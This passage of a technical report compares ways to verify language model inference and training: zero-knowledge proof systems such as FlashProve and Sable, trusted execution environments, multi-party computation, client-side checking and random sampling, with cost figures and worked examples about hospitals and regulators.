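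The verifier could combine the rows once and reuse the result, but it would have to keep the coefficients secret, because a server that knew them could choose errors that cancel. The verifier would then be a designated verifier. The test also requires the verifier to know M, so it can't be used when the model's weights are secret.

### Checking a whole network

Sumcheck, a protocol that many proof systems for neural networks use, solves both problems. It reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a single number. Suppose the company has committed to the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and claims that it adds up to 17. It treats the list as four values of a formula:

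f(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 gives the four numbers on the list, but the formula also has a value for any other a and b. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The company adds up the formula for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 8 + a. The verifier checks that a = 0 and a = 1 together give 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random a, say 10, for which 8 + a is 18. The company sends f(10, b) = −7 + 32b. The verifier checks that b = 0 and b = 1 together give −7 + 25 = 18.
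3. The verifier picks a random b, say 3, which gives 89. The company proves from its commitment that f(10, 3) is indeed 89.

If the company claims a total of 20, it has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8 + 4a, which agrees with the true formula only at a = 0. For a = 10 it gives 48 instead of 18, so the company has to justify another false number, and it will almost certainly fail at the last step. A list of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds. With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the company can put the whole exchange in a file that anyone can check.

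Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The verifier picks one random combination of the entries, much as in Freivalds' test, and sumcheck reduces the claimed value of that combination to one claim about each of the two matrices. In a neural network, the two matrices are a layer's weights and its input. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the verifier continues backwards through the network until it reaches the prompt, which it already has.

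Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication but not steps such as exponentials. For these, proof systems use a lookup argument. The company and the verifier agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5, and the computation used 2, 2 and 5. Then

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) = 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5)

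for any X. The left side has one term for each number used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by how often it was used. If the company used a 7, no term on the right could match 1/(X + 7), and the two sides would differ at almost every random X. Sumcheck can prove both sums.

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) combined these two methods in what they describe as the first zero-knowledge proof designed specifically for large language models. One difficulty was the softmax function, because each output depends on many inputs and a table of every combination would be impossibly large. They first shift the inputs so that the exponentials add up to one, and the proof includes a check that they do. They then split each shifted input into digits, look up the exponential of each digit in a small table and multiply the results. Their system could prove an inference by a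 model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took one to three seconds to check.

### Turning a model into an exact function

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output, but ordinary language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. With four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down, but adding 0.8 once gives 1,001. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. The resulting tiny differences can change which word the model outputs, and that word affects all the words after it.

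FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with an integer version whose definition fixes every rounding step. The integers also have to stay small because proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, and large values wrap around, as when 120 cases became 19 in the earlier sum modulo 101. Sable's prime is about 2 billion. A sum in one of its layers can reach about 500 million and a sum in softmax about 1 billion, so the proof includes checks that no number exceeds its limit. Without these checks, a server could change the calculation in a way that makes no difference modulo the prime.

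The integer version is less accurate than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg found that the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3%. The loss on tasks may be much smaller. For two newer Qwen3 models, scores on the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K mathematics problems stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. FlashProve's most likely token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, but its developers ran no task benchmarks.

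*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), objects that the integer version is not the model that providers run. If 7% of tokens differ and the differences are independent, a 100-token answer would match the integer version in full less than once in a thousand times. An honest company would be unable to prove most of its answers. It could serve the integer version instead, but in Solberg's tests this took 1.86 seconds for a 4,096-token request, compared with about 1.06 seconds for a fast 8-bit version of the model. Song instead proposes checking random samples of the original calculation within a rounding tolerance, which leaves some room for cheating.

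### FlashProve: 400 billion parameters

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a model provider to prove that a committed model produced a given response. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions, and tested it on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest it supports, is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Constantin reports that only one other system had proved this model before, and that it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens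 take about nine seconds.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. The work of making a proof therefore depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses, not on all 400 billion. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) adds that the system makes its proofs in batches after the model has answered. All the tokens are known by then, so it can process them together instead of one at a time. The speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests, and it drops to 17 for a single request.

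That speed can also mislead, because it counts every token the model processes. Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one output token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. A batch of 24 proofs takes about 221 seconds, or about nine seconds per checked output token. Proving a 500-token answer this way would take well over an hour. An optional setting covers a whole answer with one proof, but it applies a looser test than requiring each token to be the most likely one. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts answers that the server has cut short.

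Generating a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or about 94 times as much when compared with the most heavily loaded server. This is very low for a model of this size, but a company that wanted to prove every answer would still need at least 70 times as many GPUs for proofs as for answers.

### Sable: whole answers

A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, Solberg proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. A 16,384-token request took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents. The answer in each test was only 16 tokens long, but proving time depends almost entirely on the total length, so a longer answer within the same total should cost about the same.

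These proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, and 50 to 68 times as long for Qwen3-32B. These factors are lower than FlashProve's 72 to 94, but Solberg measured them against Sable's own, slower integer version of the model. Against a fast 8-bit version, the factor for Qwen2.5-32B is about 90. Sable's lowest factor, 17 to 21, was for a mixture of experts, but relative to the number of parameters each token uses, FlashProve was 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on that model. The factors therefore depend a lot on the speed of the inference software used for comparison.

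Sable's soundness error is about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt to guess a favourable hash output, so even an attacker who makes a huge number of attempts has almost no chance of getting a false proof accepted. The proofs are not zero-knowledge and take up hundreds of megabytes. Solberg recommends them for auditors who check models with public weights. A planned extension would prove in zero knowledge that a Sable proof is valid and make the final proof much smaller, but only some of its components exist so far.

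### Giving the client part of the work

Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues at Yale University (unrelated to Meta's model of the same name), avoids nearly all of the extra work on the server. It works only with models whose weights are public.

The server does the large matrix multiplications and sends the results to the client. The client carries out the remaining steps, such as normalisation and attention, and checks the multiplications with a faster version of Freivalds' test.

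If the client recomputed only a few random entries of each product, it could easily miss an error. For example, if the server changed one of a product's 16,384 entries, checking 100 of them would miss the change more than 99% of the time. The Yale system therefore applies an error-correcting code, which spreads a single changed entry over many positions. If the error affected a fifth of the positions, 100 random checks would miss it about twice in ten billion times. Encoding the model's matrices takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model, and anyone can verify the result because neither the weights nor the code is secret.

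Merbaum and colleagues tested the system with a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model that was too large for either client computer. A laptop without a graphics card generated 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte card generated 24 to 33. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token when it handles a single request. The Yale system also loses less accuracy because the client returns to floating-point numbers between multiplications. Its perplexity changes by no more than 0.2%.

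The clients had a fast, one-gigabit-per-second connection to the server. In this mode, the server can still read the prompt. A private mode hides the prompt with random masks, but each multiplication then requires another exchange of messages, so it is practical only over very fast connections, such as those inside a data centre.

The check mainly convinces the client that runs it. To convince the regulator, hospital A would have to store the server's intermediate results so that the regulator could repeat the check. With FlashProve or Sable, A can instead pass on the proof, which is a file.

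| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable | Maverick (Yale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| What it checks | One inference | One output token by default | The whole answer | The whole answer |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 18.78 MB | 106–477 MiB | No separate proof |
| Time to check | 1–3 s | 17–21 s | 19–56 s | The client checks during or after generation |
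| Can the weights stay secret? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### How many proofs are safe?

Each proof opens small parts of the commitment to the weights, and enough of these parts together can reveal the weights. Suppose a company has two secret weights, u and v, and commits to points on the line u + vz. One point reveals neither weight, but anyone who has seen two can work out the line and so both weights.

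Sable encodes a model's weights in much larger groups. A group of about 8.4 million weights becomes about 16.8 million points, and any half of those points are enough to recover all the weights. Each proof reveals 612 randomly chosen points per group. Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable would not keep a heavily used model secret.

FlashProve hides the weights with random values, but these protect only a limited number of proofs. According to Solberg, one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. A single H100 would take nearly five years to reach this limit, but a service with 1,000 of them would reach it in less than two days.

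The company then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. This is a minor burden, but customers also need evidence that the new commitment contains the same weights, or the company could switch models at that point. Song proposes a commitment that would hide the weights for any number of proofs.

An integer version of a model is undefined for inputs that push a number outside its permitted range, so the company cannot produce a proof for them. Whether this happens depends on the model's hidden weights. Song argues that if such failures ever occur, someone who sends enough requests can use them to learn about those weights. The company could disguise the failures by refusing some other requests at random, but dishonest refusals would then be harder to spot.

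### The proved protocol and the running code

FlashProve's developers proved the main properties of their protocol, including soundness and zero knowledge, in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wrote machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

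The Lean proofs cover a mathematical description of the protocol, not the ordinary software that customers run. Pogorelec writes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code, and that the team does not promise that the three match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended guarantees.

FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. Lean guarantees that the slower one accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, though its results matched the slower one's on every test proof. A hospital could use the faster program routinely and the slower one in a dispute.

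The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified either. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could reveal the weights, for example if it causes the program to generate poor random numbers. The company that owns the weights therefore has the most reason to audit this program, while its customers have more reason to worry about the verifier.

Small oversights can make a proof system unsound. For example, the lookup argument fails if a server uses the same false number, say 7, exactly p times, where p is the prime modulus. The terms for that number then add up to p/(X + 7), which is zero modulo p. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 720 billion lookups, far more than its prime of about 2 billion, so Sable has to split them into 726 groups. Solberg also had to add two checks per layer to an earlier version because gaps in it could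 have let numbers exceed the modulus.

### Proofs of training

The regulator in the original example wanted to know how the hospitals had trained their model. A proof of that training would have to cover every step, including the calculations that adjust the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

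Liang and colleagues instead prove how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The trainer proves the score that the committed model gets on those texts.

The trainer commits to the weights first, so it cannot adapt the model to the test. The computation required also doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

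This is similar to the attested benchmarks that Schnabl and colleagues ran inside a trusted execution environment, but it doesn't need trusted hardware. However, the trainer sees the test texts, so the auditor needs new ones for every later model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor can keep the test secret and reuse it.

The proof does not show which data the trainer used or whether the trainer followed the agreed program, although the paper's title calls it a "proof of training". For the three hospitals, it could show that their model performs well on cases the regulator chose, but not that hospital A used all five years of its records or that anyone removed the patients' names.

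*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to a narrower claim about training, the amount of computation used. Such a proof would interest a regulator whose rules depend on the size of a training run, but the hospitals' regulator would learn nothing from it about the patient records.

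## Which verification methods are practical at scale?

Proving an answer with FlashProve or Sable usually takes more than 40 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a company with millions of prompts a day cannot prove every answer. Trusted hardware adds far less overhead, while multi-party computation (MPC) tends to be even slower than proofs. Published figures are easy to misread, though, because researchers test different models on different machines.

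### The cost of trusted hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared language models running with and without a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, keeping everything else the same. With well-configured software, the TEE reduced the throughput (tokens per second) of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, by 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The largest model tested, with 397 billion parameters, lost 11% of its throughput with 4,000-token prompts and 2% with 32,000-token prompts.

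Standard software did much worse. Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one GPU, because the CPU could no longer fetch one token while the GPU worked on the next. A patch removed nearly all of this loss in a test with a 72-billion-parameter model. The encrypted channel for commands from the CPU to the GPU also adds a delay of about 12 microseconds per command. One popular program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group avoids most of this delay.

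Software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. This overhead matters most in training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly. In training on eight GPUs, the protection added 10 to 13% overhead. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which runs such servers. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, got less favourable results on a Google Cloud server with one older H100 GPU. The first token arrived 22% later with Mistral-7B and 28% later with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and throughput fell by 15% and 17% respectively. The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides them by the lower throughput measured with protection on. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer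 simultaneous requests. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not investigate the causes, but Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that better software might recover part of the loss.

### The cost of multi-party computation

Most MPC systems for language models assume semi-honest parties, so they protect privacy but don't verify the answer. *Puma* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) took up to five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, among three parties.

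In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) cut the time to generate one token after a 512-token prompt from 429 seconds to 194 with a similar model, Llama2-7B. Most numbers inside a language model lie in a narrow range, but a few are very large, and an MPC protocol has to allow for them. In Llama2-7B, these tend to appear at tokens such as full stops and line breaks. Zhao and Fang put such tokens in front of every prompt and process them in advance, so the protocol can assume a narrower range for the rest. Even so, the two parties exchanged 261 gigabytes for a single token. The method also needs a trusted dealer, who hands out random numbers beforehand.

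Smaller models are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters, processed 128 tokens in 3 seconds on two recent GPUs. Preparing each run took another 2.5 seconds and produced 37 gigabytes of keys.

The clearest evidence on malicious security comes from *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which tested semi-honest and malicious-secure versions of the same protocol on the same three servers. Processing 64 tokens with GPT-2 took 9.7 seconds with the semi-honest version and 39.3 with the malicious-secure one. Preparation, which the servers can do before the prompt arrives, took another 160 and 274 seconds, respectively. Including preparation, protection against one cheating server nearly doubled the time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that running modern large language models this way is still impractical.

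According to *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), communication in existing malicious-secure systems grows with the square of the number of parties, which leads to a "performance collapse" with large models. The paper presents a system whose communication grows in proportion to the number of parties, and reports that it runs up to 18.9 times faster than existing frameworks.

### The methods side by side

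| Method | Extra computing and delay | Data sent | Largest model in the tests | Who can check | What they must trust | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, tuned (Asad and Grunseid) | Throughput usually 1–3% lower | A short attestation | 397 billion parameters | Anyone, if the code is public | Chip makers, whoever houses the server, and reviewers of the code | B200, with and without protection |
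| TEE (Wang and colleagues) | Throughput 15–17% lower, first token 22–28% later | A short attestation | 30 billion | As above | As above | H100, with and without protection |
| Proof (FlashProve) | 72–94 times the GPU time; 59 s for one token on its own | 18.78 MB | 400 billion | Anyone | The cryptography and the checking program | H100 |
| Proof (Sable) | 41–68 times the GPU time for dense models; 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 106–477 MiB | 32 billion | Anyone | The cryptography and the checking program | RTX PRO 6000 |
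| Semi-honest MPC (*FuseFSS*) | 3 s for 128 tokens, plus 2.5 s of preparation | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys | 340 million | Nobody | Both servers follow the protocol | Two RTX PRO 6000 |
| Semi-honest MPC (Zhao and Fang) | 668 s for one token | 985 GB | Mixtral 8x7B | Nobody | Both parties follow the protocol, and the dealer is honest | Two A100 |
| Semi-honest MPC (Cheng and colleagues) | 9.7 s for 64 tokens, plus 160 s of preparation | 21 GB | GPT-2 | Nobody | All three servers follow the protocol | Three CPU servers |
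| Malicious-secure MPC (Cheng and colleagues) | 39.3 s for 64 tokens, plus 274 s of preparation | 37 GB | GPT-2 | The participants | At most one of the three servers cheats | The same three servers |
| Client does part of the work (Maverick) | Almost none for the server; 7–33 tokens per second | Intermediate results for every token | 400 billion | The client | Its own software | Laptop or desktop, plus a GPU server |
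| Federated learning with signed records (ExclaveFL) | Training less than 12% slower | 162 MB of records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds | GPT-2 | Anyone with the records | The chip maker and the hardware at every participant | AMD servers |
| Recomputing a random sample | In proportion to the sample | Stored prompts and answers | Any model the checker can run | Anyone with the model and the prompts | The choice was random | Depends on the checker |

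The only comparisons that use the same machines and models are those with and without TEE protection and those between the two versions of Cheng and colleagues' protocol. Two other comparisons use the same type of GPU but different models. On H100s, a TEE reduced throughput by less than a fifth, while generating a FlashProve proof took at least 72 times as much GPU time as generating the answer. On RTX PRO 6000s, Sable's proofs and *FuseFSS*'s private computation both took about 23 milliseconds per token, but Sable's model was nearly a hundred times larger. This second comparison is rough because the models and prompt lengths differ and *FuseFSS* uses two GPUs, but it suggests that hiding a prompt with MPC takes far more computation than proving the answer.

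### Checking a random sample

If proving or recomputing every answer is too expensive, a customer can check a few at random. Suppose a share f of the answers is false and the customer fully checks k random ones. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the answers are false and hospital A checks 300 at random, its chance of finding at least one false answer is about 95%, whether the company gave ten thousand answers or ten million. At the price Solberg calculated for 4,096-token requests, 300 Sable proofs would cost about $19. If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to 26%, and A would need to check about 3,000 answers to get back to 95%.

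The company must not know in advance which answers A will check. It should commit to all its answers before A chooses, and A should treat a refusal to prove one as a failure. Otherwise, the company could limit its cheating to answers it will not have to prove.

Sampling is good at deterring a company from switching to a cheaper model, because the company must switch often to save much and frequent switches are likely to be caught, but it is unlikely to catch a single decisive lie. If one of a million answers is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 950,000 checks. Hospital A should therefore ask for a proof of every answer on which a serious decision depends and sample only the rest.

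The same idea can reduce the computation needed to prove a single result. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) lets a model's owner and a data seller calculate how useful the seller's data would be, without either revealing everything. Its "cut-and-choose" audit requires proofs only for randomly chosen parts of the model's computation. An audit of four layers in a 32-layer model would catch a single false layer only one time in eight. Such odds can be enough if getting caught is expensive, and PrivaDE can make both sides pay a deposit that they lose if caught cheating.

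PrivaDE also uses sampling to check the data. The seller commits to every record and publishes a small subset meant to represent the whole. The buyer then picks random records, and the seller proves in zero knowledge that each resembles something in the subset. The buyer can also replace its model with a smaller imitation, and the seller sees the imitation's middle section. With these shortcuts, the online part of the protocol takes 45 seconds for a small network that recognises digits and up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters, which are still far smaller than a large language model.

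### Recomputing answers that differ slightly

Recomputing an answer is the simplest check, but rounding can make two correct runs give different answers. A checker who requires identical answers will therefore accuse some honest companies.

TOPLOC, a method that Solberg discusses, uses a tolerance to allow for rounding differences. The company supplies a fingerprint of some of the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. A checker with the same model recomputes the activations and tests whether they match the fingerprint closely enough. Since the checker already has the answer, it can process all the tokens together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Solberg describes this evidence as approximate and statistical. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also leaves some room for small deliberate changes.

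In refereed re-execution, several servers perform the same computation. If two of them disagree, a referee finds the first step where their results differ and repeats only that step. Each question halves the range of steps to search, so the referee can find one step among a million with about 20 questions. One honest server is enough to expose a false result. But the computation has to be identical to the last digit on every server, or rounding differences will make honest servers disagree.

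Forcing identical results slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). If the GPUs split each layer between them, as they often do for larger models, existing methods of forcing identical results reduce the bandwidth for exchanging data by 64 to 89%.

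In all these methods, the checker repeats part of the computation, so it needs the model's weights. It usually needs the prompt too, because the activations depend on it. This works for a customer who checks its own prompts on a model with public weights. But the regulator could not check summaries of hospital A's notes without reading the notes, and a company with a secret model would have to show the checker its weights. The checker could run inside a TEE to keep both secret, but everyone would have to trust the hardware again. Pal and colleagues' hidden test tokens avoid giving the user the weights, but a token takes 22 seconds because the provider has to compute on hidden data.

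### Which methods are in use?

Outsiders can see some TEE use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. Miller estimates that providers running models in TEEs handle at most 125 billion tokens a day there, or 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month before 11 November 2026, and none after that. Total TEE use is larger, because Apple, Google and Meta run their own private-inference systems and OpenAI is testing one.

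These services use TEEs mainly to protect privacy, and the breaches at Phala and NEAR AI showed that even this protection can fail. Their attestations can show which program handles a prompt, but a customer who wants to verify an answer also needs evidence of which model produced it. Venice's attested claims, for example, did not cover the model's weights.

Google's system for learning new words from phone keyboards lets outsiders inspect the approved programs, but they cannot check whether the phones' data is genuine or whether a total includes every contribution. The MPC systems in the table are research prototypes, and even if a company offered them as a service, most would protect only privacy, not the correctness of the results.

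Research has the same bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models. Of these, 44.2% concerned the model's behaviour, such as whether users can trick it into breaking its rules. Only 13.3% concerned service integrity, accountability, or availability and cost. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions that must hold for every prompt x:

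D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

Here S is what the provider actually runs, M\* is the model in the contract, and D measures how much the probabilities of their answers differ. The second condition requires the bill, c, to equal the published price, π, of the tokens actually used, τ. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider only if that provider offers it.

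### A user of a hosted model

If hospital A mainly wants to keep the company from reading its notes, a TEE is the only method in the table that does this at close to normal speed. Hospital A should insist that the attestation cover the model's weights as well as the software. Merbaum and colleagues agree that TEEs perform well enough for practical use, but warn that the guarantees TEEs offer may not always hold.

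If the notes are not sensitive and the weights are public, A can avoid trusting hardware. Maverick lets A check every answer as it arrives, and Sable would let an auditor check a sample later. For a model with secret weights, FlashProve can provide evidence about a few important tokens or a looser check of the whole answer.

The company could also combine the two approaches by running the model in a TEE and generating proofs there for a random sample of answers. Someone who broke the TEE could read the notes but not produce a valid proof of a false answer. This seems best for a hospital that needs both privacy and some evidence that doesn't depend on a chip maker. It would need software that generates proofs inside the TEE, which few customers could demand today.

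### The hospitals and their regulator

Hospitals A, B and C want to train a model together, so most of the table doesn't apply to them. FlashProve, Sable and Maverick check a model's answers, not its training, and the MPC figures are also for answers. The most practical choice is to train in a TEE on a rented server, which adds 10 to 13% overhead if the job needs several GPUs. This is reasonable as long as the cloud company has no stake in the result.

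If the hospitals refuse to let patient data leave their premises, they can use federated learning with a signed log of every training step. The slowdown is similar, but each hospital then houses the hardware used to verify its own training, so the regulator would want to inspect or seal those machines.

The hospitals don't need trusted hardware for simple statistics, such as the total number of cases, because MPC with a public proof is fast enough.

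None of this would reveal invented patients. Sampling is more useful for finding them than any proof in the table. If 500 of a hospital's 50,000 records are invented, an inspector who tries to trace 300 random records to real patients has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The regulator is not allowed to see the records itself, but the law might allow an independent inspector to see 300 of them.

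### Governments checking an agreement on AI training

Suppose several governments agree to limit how their companies train AI models. Each wants to check the others without revealing its own companies' secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification today can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

The argument for relying on hardware now is that data centres already have GPUs with a protected mode, which keeps the weights and data secret at low cost. Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their throughput, and a company would probably resist an expensive inspection system for the same reason. Attestation also makes cheating harder than lying on a form, because the cheat has to find a flaw or tamper with a machine.

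Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the chips, and that governments cannot base an international agreement on trust in any one company's supply chain. The physical attacks on TEEs strengthen this objection, because a government that wants to cheat may control the data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also say that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years, but that delay is a weaker argument against the protected modes data centres already have.

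They propose combining commitments, network monitoring and random checks:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training plan, its data and the model's starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device owned by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a training step at random. The company repeats that step and proves in zero knowledge that it matches the plan, the hashes and the recorded traffic.

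Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate put the cost of proving training at about 500,000 times the cost of training, but the new estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs. The company would need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from 100 steps. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype in about three years, but list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

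*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a version that doesn't require faster proofs. Network taps again create a fixed record of what the company computed, and the company keeps the underlying data. The verifier later picks a random sample of that data, which the company enters into a secure environment that releases only the information both sides agreed on. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring protect the taps and the environment. Both sides need to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated computation once they become practical.

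Governments that already have inspectors in one another's data centres could start with TEEs and add network taps, so that a forged attestation would also have to match the recorded traffic. Without inspectors, attestation from a data centre that the suspected government controls is weak evidence. Random checks cover only known machines. A secret data centre has no taps and publishes no hashes, so governments would need other evidence to find one, such as records of chip sales or electricity use.
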